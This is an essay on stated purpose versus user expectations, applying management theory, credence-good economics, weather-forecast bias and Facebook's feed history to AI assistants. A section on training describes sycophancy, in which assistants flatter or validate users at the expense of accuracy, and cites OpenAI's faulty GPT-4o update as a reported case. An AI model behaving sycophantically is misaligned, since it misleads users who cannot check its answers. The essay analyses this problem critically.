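# What business are you in? Stated purpose and user expectations in AI products

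## What does it mean to ask what business you are in?

"What business are you in?" is a question from management theory about how a company should understand its work. It became well known through Peter Drucker, who wrote about management from the 1940s until his death in 2005, and Theodore Levitt, who taught marketing at Harvard Business School. Both told managers to look for the answer in what customers want from a product, and warned that a description of the product would mislead them. Drucker used a version of the question as a chapter title in *The Practice of Management* (1954).

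The question now applies to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make them publish statements of what they are for, but users have their own expectations. The companies also train the assistants partly on which answers users like. Because users sometimes prefer a less accurate answer, "what the customer wants" can mean either the answer they like best or the most accurate one.

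### Drucker's customer and Levitt's railroads

Drucker and Maciariello's *Management*, the revised edition of a book that Drucker first published in 1973, argues that the purpose of a business lies outside the business and is to create a customer. Drucker thought most businessmen and economists would say that a business exists to make money. He considered that answer useless because it does not describe what any particular business does. Nobody learns what a uranium prospector does from hearing that he hopes to get rich. Customers pay for what a product does for them, so their view of it determines what the company is selling. In an abridged 1979 edition, quoted in University College Cork's *Was Peter Drucker wrong?*, Drucker wrote that "what the customer thinks he or she is buying" is decisive and determines what the business produces and whether it will prosper.

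Drucker's best-known case is Cadillac. Nicholas Dreystadt, a former service mechanic, took over the luxury car maker during the Depression, when it was close to going under. He decided that Cadillac competed with diamonds and mink coats, because its buyers wanted status more than transport. Drucker credited this answer with saving the company, which he described as a major growth business within two years or so. This is Drucker's account of a single turnaround, and Dreystadt presumably changed other things too. But it shows how the question can change who a company sees as its competitors and what it considers a better product. A lower price, for example, might well have made a Cadillac worse for buyers who wanted status.

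What customers want also varies from person to person and changes as they age. Drucker's *Understanding What the Customer Buys* describes a teenage girl who wants a shoe to be fashionable and doesn't think about how long it will last. A few years later, as a young mother, she looks for durability, price and comfort. Drucker told managers to ask customers what they want instead of guessing.

Levitt (1960) turned the idea into a polemic in *Marketing Myopia*. He argued that the American railroads were in trouble even though the need to move passengers and freight had grown. They had let cars, trucks and airplanes take their customers because they assumed they were in the railroad business rather than the transportation business. In his view, Hollywood made the same mistake by thinking of its business as movies rather than entertainment, so it treated television as a threat instead of an opportunity.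 Levitt even argued that drivers buy the right to continue driving rather than gasoline, and would gladly stop going to filling stations if they could.

One of Levitt's lesser-known examples bears more directly on AI. Detroit's car makers spent millions on consumer research but failed to foresee the demand for compact cars. He argued that they failed because they had only asked customers to choose between the kinds of cars they had already decided to offer. A company can collect many preferences this way and still not know what people want.

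Levitt later had reservations about his influence. In a commentary accompanying the article's 1975 reprint, he called it a manifesto, not a prescription, and credited Drucker with much of the insight. He also complained that some companies had developed "marketing mania," becoming obsessed with customers' every passing whim at a cost customers would not pay. So the customer-first tradition included a warning against simply chasing what people seem to like.

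### Kay's objection

The main objection to Levitt is that a company's abilities also define its business. Kay (1995), in *Learning to define the core business*, traced Levitt's error to the word "business", which covers both markets and industries. Consumer needs define a market, so washing machines and laundries are in the same market. An industry depends on what firms know how to do. Washing machines and refrigerators are in the same industry because both are white boxes with motors, sold through similar channels, although nobody would use one in place of the other.

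Levitt's advice to the railroads looks much weaker once customers' needs are separated from a company's skills. Airlines and railways both serve travellers, but a railway has no special skill at running an airline and no reason to expect better results than any other newcomer. Oil companies provided something like a test after the oil shock of 1974, when many of them decided they were in the energy business and bought coal mines. In his 1975 commentary, Levitt counted the move into coal among the spectacular successes of his idea. Twenty years later, Kay judged that the oil companies' ventures into other energy markets had ranged from disappointing to disastrous, and few of them survived. Coal and oil met similar needs, but digging coal took different skills from running an integrated oil company.

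Other critics made the same point. Prahalad and Hamel (1990), in *The Core Competence of the Corporation*, had already argued that executives in the 1990s would be judged on their ability to identify and exploit what their companies did well. Mintzberg (2018), in *“Marketing Myopia” Myopia*, called Levitt's idea a good one "within reason", but asked how a few clever words on paper could enable a railroad to fly airplanes. He recalled a ball-bearing company that had redefined its mission as "reducing friction". Ries' *Management Myopia* (2013) points out that the successful American railroads narrowed their business to freight, and that the four largest were profitable every year for a decade. This shows that railroads could succeed without becoming "transportation companies". It doesn't prove that narrow definitions work better, because Ries chose his winners after the event, much as Levitt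 had chosen his losers.

Much of the principle holds despite Kay's objection. In *The Theory of the Business*, Drucker (1994) described every organisation as resting on three kinds of assumptions. Assumptions about its environment define what it gets paid for, those about its mission define what results it considers meaningful, and those about its core competencies define where it has to excel. The assumptions have to fit both one another and reality. Kay's objection concerns the competencies. It refutes the advice to expand into anything that serves the same need, but not the claim that customers' beliefs determine what they are paying for now.

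Sears, the American retailer, learned this in 1981. It saw itself as the informed buyer for the American family, and had done very well selling car insurance and diamond rings on that basis. It then bought the brokerage Dean Witter and put Dean Witter offices in Sears stores. The move failed because the public did not think of investments as consumer goods. Dean Witter recovered once Sears ran it separately, outside the stores, which suggests the brokerage was competent enough and the problem was what shoppers thought a Sears store was for.

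Similarly, an AI company can be good at training language models without knowing whether its customers think they are buying a reference book, an adviser or a companion.

### Four things to keep apart

"What the customer wants" is too loose a phrase for this job. People who use it may have any of these in mind:

- *Stated purpose* is what an organisation says its product is for, in its mission, marketing or terms.
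- *User expectation* is what users believe they are getting when they choose the product. This is Drucker's "thinks he or she is buying".
- *Approval* is users' immediate favourable reaction, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a preferred answer.
- *User interest* is what leaves the user better off, whether or not the user notices or rewards it.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, draw similar distinctions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separated revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, from informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed. Approval is close to revealed preference. User interest is closer to informed preference, though not identical, since even a well-informed person can want something that does her no good. *The Ethics of Advanced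 AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects to treating all human feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

An invented example shows the differences. A company sells a budgeting app with the promise "Save more every month". Dana downloads it because she believes it will tell her how much she can safely spend before payday. After she sees the figure, the app asks her to tap a happy or an unhappy face. She owes $4,000 on a credit card at 24% a year, which costs her about $80 a month, and she has a $500 car insurance bill due next week. It is in her interest to clear the debt and have the $500 ready.

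| Pair | How the app can pull them apart |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose and user expectation | The app moves $50 a week into savings, as promised. Dana thought it only reported on her money, and her card payment at the supermarket fails. |
| Stated purpose and approval | A monthly notice tells Dana that she has saved nothing. It serves the promise, and she taps the unhappy face. |
| Stated purpose and user interest | Dana puts $200 a month into an account that pays 4% while her debt costs 24%. She saves more every month and would be better off paying down the card. |
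| User expectation and approval | One version of the app shows $600 left to spend. Another sets aside the insurance money and shows $100. Dana expects a safe figure, but she prefers the version that shows $600. |
| User expectation and user interest | The app gives Dana the correct $100, which is all she expected of it. A cheaper loan to replace the card debt would help her far more, and it never occurs to her that a budgeting app could suggest one. |
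| Approval and user interest | The app congratulates Dana for keeping to a budget that is too high. She enjoys the praise, and the debt grows. |

The $600 figure is the example to keep in mind for AI assistants. Dana still wants a figure she can trust from the app, but she rewards one she should not trust because she cannot tell the difference when she taps.

All of this assumes that Dana is the only customer, and she may not be. Drucker and Maciariello write that the ultimate user is always a customer but never the only one, because most businesses have at least two. A carpet maker has to satisfy both the building contractor and the homeowner. A food company has to persuade grocers to stock its product and shoppers to want it, and each is buying something different. Suppose the budgeting app is free because a credit card company pays for it in return for new cardholders. The app's maker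 then has a paying customer that gains when Dana borrows. The buyer and the user of an AI assistant can also want different things, without any bad intentions. An employer that buys one for its staff may want shorter calls with customers, while the staff member using it wants to get the answer right.

### How companies make an AI assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it can continue a piece of writing, but nobody has yet trained it to be a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT does this training. Its developers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the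 developers' system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The scores come from *reward signals*, and there are several of them. OpenAI's list includes whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful, whether they are safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The company also has to decide how much each signal counts. In a much simplified version with only two signals, the total reward for an answer is

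reward = *w* × correctness + (1 − *w*) × liking,

where *w* is the weight on correctness, between 0 and 1. Say that a blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, and a soothing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.8 the blunt answer wins, by 0.80 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.5 the soothing answer wins, by 0.75 to 0.65. The changeover comes at *w* = 0.625. Users' tastes and the answers themselves are the same in both cases, and only the developer's weighting has moved.

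The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science, to systems that use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. With these systems, too, somebody has to decide which final answers deserve a high score. None of the signals that OpenAI names directly measures what users expect. Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparisons record approval of answers the model has already produced, and Levitt made roughly the same complaint about Detroit.

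*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. If Dana tells an assistant that she plans to skip three months of card payments to build up her savings, a sycophantic reply praises her discipline, while a sound one warns her about late fees and mounting interest. Agreeing with Dana when she is right is not sycophancy, and neither is being kind to her. OpenAI's description of sycophancy also includes validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's stated purpose excludes such behavior, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the Model Spec's instruction to models, "don't be sycophantic". Yet in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 account of a faulty update, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

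### Customers or mission

A company that makes an assistant can either provide what customers think they are buying, as Drucker and Levitt advised, or pursue its own mission even when users came for something else.

Both positions can require a company to avoid answers that users rate highly. If Dana thinks she is buying accurate answers, flattering ones don't give her what she expects, no matter how often she taps the happy face. A company that takes her expectation seriously therefore has as much reason to avoid flattery as one with a mission of truthfulness. The positions conflict when the user's expectation differs from the company's mission. Suppose Dana opens an assistant late at night after a quarrel with her sister, expecting a friend who will take her side. An assistant that agrees with her meets that expectation. One built to give sound advice would suggest that her sister may have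 a point, and Dana might reasonably feel that she had not asked for advice.

Drucker only partly fits the customer camp. Alongside "What is our business?" he wanted managers to ask "What should our business be?", and he gave mission its own place in the theory of the business. But he also insisted that the mission fit reality, and Sears shows the danger of assuming that customers share a company's idea of itself. The customer position is also difficult to apply, because a company cannot infer expectations from ratings. It would have to find out what people believe they are getting when they open an assistant, and whether they would still want it if they knew what they were actually getting.

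## How can a product please its users and serve them badly?

Dana taps the happy face under the $600 figure because she cannot tell that the figure is wrong. Economists call a product a *credence good* when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Much of what people ask an AI assistant for is at least partly a credence good, including most advice about health, money and other people.

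### Goods that buyers never get to judge

Products differ in when the buyer finds out how good they are. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an example of an ordinary good, which everybody already understands. Buyers can inspect clothes before they pay, and they find out how good a wine is when they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added products whose quality the buyer doesn't learn even after using them.

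Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time. A patient who loses a healthy appendix recovers like one who needed the operation. Patients may also wrongly blame a dentist when a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up starts to hurt.

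Suppose one garage replaces brake shoes only for the quarter of its customers who need them, and another replaces everybody's. All the customers drive away with working brakes, so both garages get good ratings. A garage that left the brakes squealing would soon get complaints. Ratings therefore discourage faults that drivers notice, but not unnecessary work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry about having paid for nothing after they have settled the bill. But because this worry applies equally to every garage, it doesn't help them choose one.

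More competition may not solve the problem. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market whose customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it. They found no equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, without fraud. The result is theoretical, and real garages also face inspectors and lawsuits. The problem can also arise with an honest seller, who is probably a better comparison for an AI assistant. A mechanic who sincerely overestimates wear gets the same ratings as a cheat, and those ratings give him no reason to change his mind.

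### Why an agreeable source looks reliable

People who prefer agreeable answers need not be vain or lazy. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, found that news could be biased even if readers had no wish to see their beliefs confirmed and reporters had no views to promote (Chicago Booth, *Spin Cycle*). Readers who cannot check a source judge it partly by whether it fits what they already believe. This is reasonable, because a source that contradicts something they have good grounds to believe is more likely than usual to be mistaken.

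Suppose, for example, that Dana is 80% sure her bank charges nothing for repaying a loan early (claim A) rather than charging a fee (claim B). She asks a source that, as far as she can tell, is equally likely to be always right or right only 60% of the time.

A perfect source says A whenever A is true, so Dana expects it to say A 80% of the time. A fallible source says A if A is true and it gets the answer right, or if B is true and it gets the answer wrong:

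0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

So a perfect source is more likely than a fallible one to say A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the source is perfect after it has said A:

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56) = 0.40 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 59%

A perfect source would say B 20% of the time and a fallible one 44% of the time. After hearing B, the chance that the source is perfect is

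(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.44) = 0.10 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 31%

Dana started at 50%, and she has made no mistake in either calculation.

Now suppose she repays the loan and sees whether the bank takes a fee. Her earlier belief about the fee no longer matters. A perfect source is always right and a fallible one is right 60% of the time, so a correct answer, whether A or B, raises the chance that the source is perfect to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. A wrong answer lowers it to zero.

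Consider a seller that knows there is a fee and cares only about its reputation with Dana. If she never finds out, the truth leaves its reputation at 31%, while false reassurance raises it to 59%. If she is certain to find out, the truth earns 62.5% and reassurance earns nothing. Honesty starts to pay when the chance of her finding out, *r*, is high enough that

0.3125 × (1 − *r*) + 0.625 × *r* > 0.588 × (1 − *r*)

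which happens at about 31%. If Dana had been 95% sure that there was no fee, the figure would have been about 45%. The more confident the user is, the more tempting it is to leave her in error.

The chance of being found out does less to improve a mediocre source. Suppose a source starts from the same belief as Dana, then finds signs of a fee in evidence that is right 60% of the time. A is still 73% likely, so the source does best by agreeing with her even if she is certain to check.

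Dana might also realise that sources have this incentive. If the truth never comes out, perfect sources are always honest, and fallible ones say whatever helps their reputation, then a fallible source will report some of its B findings as A as long as A earns it more trust. It stops when it says A 80% of the time, as a perfect source does, because Dana then learns nothing about its quality from either answer. Reaching that rate requires misreporting about 55% of its B findings. Her estimate stays at 50% whatever the source says, so the slant gains it nothing. But she loses information, because the source now says A in 82% of the cases where A is true and in 73% of those where it is false. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that bias can arise in this way even though it leaves everybody worse off.

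They predicted less bias where consumers receive independent evidence of the truth. They also expected more bias in stories whose outcomes take a long time to emerge, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006).

### Paying for the part that shows

Employers have a related problem with bonuses. Economists had long thought of pay as a way to reward effort, so it puzzled them that many employees get a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why a fixed wage can make sense even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks that compete for the same hours, and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on whatever the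 tests leave out.

Suppose an adviser works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between pleasing clients and checking her figures. On a salary, she spends 20 hours on each because her employer asked her to. If the employer then offers a dollar for every good rating, she spends all 40 hours pleasing clients, because checking earns her nothing extra. A ten-cent bonus would have the same effect, since she has no preference of her own between the two tasks. Real advisers usually care about doing the job properly, so they would shift less of their time, but in the same direction. An employer that cannot measure the checking may do better to drop the bonus. It could also split the job so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the checking on a salary.

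The argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If clients could tell when an adviser had checked her figures, a bonus for good ratings would lead her to check more. The argument also assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus; otherwise, a fixed wage would produce none. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much users' approval should count in training an assistant.

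### Users who want two things

Dana doesn't know that the $600 is wrong, but people who lose an evening to their phones usually know that something went wrong, and many regret it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. The platform in the model is meant to make users better off, but it can only observe their *engagement*, meaning how much and how often they use it.

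Suppose Sam opens a video app to relax. On reflection, each video is worth 3 points to him, and the time it takes is worth 2. He watches five and comes out 5 points ahead. The platform then finds videos that are harder to stop watching but worth only 2.1 points each. Sam now watches 30 and comes out 3 points ahead, so he uses the app six times as much and gets less out of it. After another change, he watches 60 videos worth 1.9 points each, which leaves him 6 points worse off than if he had never opened the app, and he deletes it.

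The engagement figures rise from 5 to 30 to 60 and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derived from their model both the long sessions that give users very little and the steady growth that ends when users quit "cold turkey". Sam keeps watching on impulse, but he can still decide on reflection whether to open the app.

More engagement is not always a bad sign. If the platform had found videos worth 4 points each and Sam had watched eight of them, he would have come out 16 points ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that whether more engagement is good for users depends on the kind of content a platform moves towards. A company cannot tell from engagement figures alone whether someone watched eight good videos or eight compulsive ones.

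### A test on rain

Weather forecasting looks like a hard case for these theories, because users find out within days whether it rained. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of forecasts from The Weather Channel's website, starting in November 2004, with observations from weather stations near 42 places in the United States. They wanted to know whether the forecasts were *calibrated*. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 20% of the occasions when they give a 20% chance of rain, for example.

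The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. If those forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have rained about 990 times, but it rained about 270 times, or 5.5%. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23.2% and it rained 18.0% of the time, an overstatement of 5.2 percentage points. From April to September the overstatement was 8.6 points. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the errors were mainly in forecasts of a low chance of rain.

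The usual explanation comes from a magazine article by the writer Nate Silver, which Curry (2012) quotes in *The weatherman is not a moron*. People don't mind when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out fine, but they curse him when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecast had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble." In an extract from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver says that the bias is deliberate, that the company admits to it, and that it results from the company's economic incentives.

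Bickel and Kim worked closely with the same Bruce Rose, and they never mentioned customers in their paper. They suggested that the cause was how the forecasts were edited. The channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the percentages directly. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the percentages that would fit the new description. Any chance of precipitation up to 29% counted as dry, so the software appears to have treated all the low percentages as nearly equivalent.

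Both accounts may be true. A company has little reason to fix a tool that predicts too much rain if few people complain about it. But the calibration figures cannot show a motive, and the evidence for one is mostly what Rose told Silver.

Evidence that users resent missed rain and false alarms differently is also thin. The Irish Times' *Person caught in downpour while cutting the grass* (2026) reports a complaint to Met Éireann, Ireland's weather service, after heavy rain followed a forecast that put the chance below 5%. Such a forecast can be good even if a downpour occasionally follows it. In the survey *That's not what my app says*, a significant majority of respondents did not consider a rain forecast wrong if they stayed dry but it rained nearby, which suggests some tolerance of false alarms. But a reviewer on The Weather Channel's App Store page complains that about 90% of the app's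 rain warnings aren't followed by rain.

A wet bias overstates small chances of rain, which stops users from deciding for themselves what risk to accept. Given the right number, someone in a good suit might take an umbrella at a 5% chance, and someone in a T-shirt might not bother at 30%. Carrying an umbrella for no reason is a small inconvenience, but exaggeration matters more to people planning a day out. Chester Zoo has complained that a single rain cloud on an app can put off visitors on a day that will be mostly dry.

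### Later checks

The bias later became more complicated than the usual account of it. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 734 stations between 2008 and 2010. It left out same-day forecasts, so the two studies can be compared only for forecasts made at least one day ahead.

| Average error in the stated chance of rain, one day ahead | October–March | April–September |
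|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | +1.4 points | +6.4 points |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | +3.2 points | +0.6 points |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | −1.7 points | −3.0 points |

The warm-season bias had almost disappeared, but the bias in the colder months had grown. Three to seven days ahead, The Weather Channel now predicted too little rain, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of overstating the chance of rain so that users aren't caught out. Its "20%" forecasts had also become more accurate. For forecasts one to nine days ahead, Bickel and colleagues found that rain followed 16% of them in California and Nevada, and their companion table gives 14% for four states in the upper Midwest. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 5.5%, which is for same-day forecasts.

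The government's National Weather Service tended to underestimate the chance of rain. This may be partly because the service usually leaves a 10% chance off its page, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

Bickel and colleagues found better evidence of a company changing its forecasts to suit its audience. The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take that number for ignorance. Where it rains about one day in five, 50% is a strong forecast. Among forecasts made eight days ahead, Bickel and Kim had counted only 95 of 50% and 4,082 of 60%. Bickel and colleagues judged that the policy made the forecasts worse.

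Even forecasters with nothing to sell can be afraid of looking unsure. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. As Silver recounts in the article that Curry quotes, the service published the 49-foot prediction but deliberately left out the margin of error. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. The forecasters later told researchers that they had feared the public would lose confidence in them. The service has since recognized that it needs to communicate uncertainty as fully as possible.

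Popularity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The Weather Channel ran the most popular weather website in 2011, with over 41 million users a month, but Bickel and colleagues found that in most cases it added no skill to the free forecasts from the government's National Weather Service. They measured skill as the share of forecasting error that a provider removes compared with always quoting the average frequency of rain. For forecasts one day ahead in the colder months, the National Weather Service removed 47% of the error and The Weather Channel removed 42%. Differences in timing favoured the National Weather Service in the western states, but it also led in the Northeast, where the timing was identical. Users may have had other good reasons to prefer The Weather Channel, such as its television coverage or forecasts that better matched their waking hours.

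British weather apps may also have a wet bias. *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* (Rhodes, 2026) reports tests by University of Reading meteorologists for the consumer organisation Which?. In Reading, the BBC Weather and Met Office apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, and it rained 12% of the time. Rhodes takes this to mean that the apps overstate the chance of rain, but a calibrated app could produce the same gap. If it gave a 60% chance on 17 days out of 100 and a 2% chance on the other 83, it would rain on about 12 of the 100 days. Even a real bias might not come from a wish to sell more forecasts, because the BBC and the Met Office are public bodies.

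### When accuracy pays

People can use a bad forecast every day without noticing that it is bad. In Bickel and Kim's data, more than a quarter of same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain, so a daily user would see about a hundred of them a year. She would expect rain on about 20 of those days and get it on five or six. A year of careful notes would reveal the problem, but hardly anyone keeps notes, and a single 20% forecast cannot be proved wrong. Rain is easy to check, but for anyone who doesn't count, the probability is close to a credence good, one whose quality users can't judge even after using it. Even false certainty can survive repeated checking. Silver cites a study of television forecasters in Kansas City which found that when they gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry a third of the time.

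Expert reviewers matter because they can do the counting once for everybody, as the Reading meteorologists did, and companies then have a reason to compete on the results. The Weather Company (2025), which owns The Weather Channel's digital services, advertises that the testing firm ForecastWatch has ranked it the world's most accurate forecaster every year since 2017. Rhodes reports that The Weather Channel also came first of five apps, ahead of the BBC and the Met Office, in a separate two-week test in two places. These rankings cover more than rain, so they don't prove that it now rains 20% of the time when The Weather Channel forecasts a 20% chance. The reviewers may also not be fully independent, since The Weather Company commissioned the ForecastWatch study, according to the App Store listing.

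Competition helps for a similar reason. Gentzkow and Shapiro argued that it can reduce bias among independently owned news outlets, where one outlet's report can expose another's distortion. Chiu and Karni's garages had no such check, because customers could not use one mechanic's work to judge another's. If users cannot tell which company is right, companies can compete just as well by telling them what they expect to hear.

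Users can check some of an AI assistant's work right away, but not all of it. A user finds out within seconds whether a spreadsheet formula runs. If she takes an assistant's advice to leave her job, she may not know for years whether the advice was good, and she will never see what would have happened if she had stayed.

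## What happens when a platform follows its users' behaviour away from its stated purpose?

Facebook started with a promise to keep people in touch with their friends, and dating apps with a promise to find them a partner. Unlike weather forecasters, who rarely learn what people do after reading a forecast, these companies record nearly everything users do on their platforms, from how long they watch a video to whether they answer a message, and adjust their products accordingly.

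### Facebook's two customers

When Facebook prepared to sell shares to the public in 2012, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors he had built it to make the world "more open and connected". Users had good reason to believe him. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, people who opened the app in the early 2010s mostly saw what their friends had posted, such as a status update or a baby picture.

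Users have never had to pay for Facebook. Advertisers pay, and they value an app more when people spend more time on it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024. Users would rather not see the ads, since a small group who were shown none spent 7% more time on Facebook. But when Meta offered ad-free versions in Europe from €5.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users took them. Facebook therefore has two kinds of customer in Drucker's sense, its users and its advertisers.

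In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over videos and news that people took in passively. The change seemed to put the mission first, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook still needed a way to measure a meaningful interaction. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, it gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. This score replaced an earlier measure of engagement and was meant to track Facebook's mission, but it counted a quarrel as highly as a friendly conversation. In a simplified version that ignores how close the people are, a baby picture with 40 likes and two long comments scores 100. A post accusing the school board of lying, with five likes and ten long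 comments from arguing neighbours, scores 305. The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and political parties making their posts more sensational and outraged to suit the new system.

### How friends' posts became a minor part of the feed

The 2018 change didn't keep friends at the centre of Facebook for long. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook on content from friends, and 7% of their time on Instagram, which Meta also owns. Most of the rest went to short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks for each user. Friends' share of the time on Facebook had fallen by almost a quarter in the previous two years, which implies that it was about 22% in January 2023.

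These figures come from Meta's internal data, and they helped Meta win an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, had accused the company of monopolising "personal social networking", a market it defined to include Snapchat but not TikTok or YouTube. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta's apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube too, and that Meta has no monopoly in that larger market. Meta's best defence was that its products are no longer mainly about friends. It made the same point to an appeals court in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still pressing its appeal in October.

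In the Meta trial, the District Court found that people post less in public than they used to. They moved their conversations to private messages and group chats, while their lists of Facebook friends filled up with people they had known years ago. One internal presentation included a warning that Instagram was running out of posts by friends and family to show. Meanwhile, phone networks became fast enough for video, and people proved happy to watch strangers on TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018. Meta copied it with Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the feed and cost Meta revenue in the short term. The trial evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Meta hid friends' posts to sell more advertising.

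The 17% figure also understates how much Meta's products still connect people, because some of the sharing that used to happen in the feed has moved to private messages on WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta owns. The feed has lost much of its original purpose, but the company hasn't entirely abandoned that purpose.

### What users said and what they did

The FTC relied on surveys in which users told Meta they wanted to see more from their friends, which economists call a *stated preference*. The judge gave more weight to Meta's experiments, which recorded *revealed preferences*, meaning the preferences users showed through their behaviour.

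| What Meta did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed some Facebook users 20% more posts from friends, and others 20% fewer | Time on Facebook hardly changed in either group |
| Gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld it from a comparison group | Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it |

The judge concluded that Meta was a company "giving its customers what they want". That is a reasonable answer to the FTC's argument that Meta could neglect its users because they had nowhere else to go, but a weaker answer to the question of whether users are better off.

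The test of friends' posts made only a small change to the feed. If friends account for 15% of a feed, showing 20% more of their posts raises their share to 18%, and many of the added posts will come from half-forgotten classmates. The judge himself described them as "marginal posts from marginal friends". No experiment on individual feeds could recreate the Facebook of 2010, because the user's friends would also have to start posting again. Time on the app may also fail to show what users prefer, since a user who would much rather read about her sister than watch a stranger cook might spend ten minutes there in either case.

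The Reels result is harder to dismiss because people opened Instagram more often and abandoned it less, and those are more deliberate choices than staying longer on a visit. They suggest that many users liked Reels even after they had put the phone down, though much less than the 48% increase in time implies. Most of that increase came from longer visits, since the number of visits rose by only about 10% and each became roughly a third longer. The model of inconsistent preferences predicts long visits when people keep watching on impulse.

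The judge had good reason to distrust some surveys. Meta regularly asks people whether its apps care about their users and are good for the world, which are largely questions about the company's reputation. The scores rose when Zuckerberg announced he would give away much of his fortune, and they differ widely between countries where the apps are identical. Bad press is a less likely explanation when users ask for more posts from friends, because that is a specific request about the product.

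### Paying people to leave

Researchers can assess users' interests more directly by paying some users to stay off a platform and asking how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in a randomised experiment on 2,897 people in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated Facebook spent more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. They also continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

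Yet participants wanted an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. A month without it lowered that amount by only $14 to $18, or 8 to 10%.

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment with Meta's cooperation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. All had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

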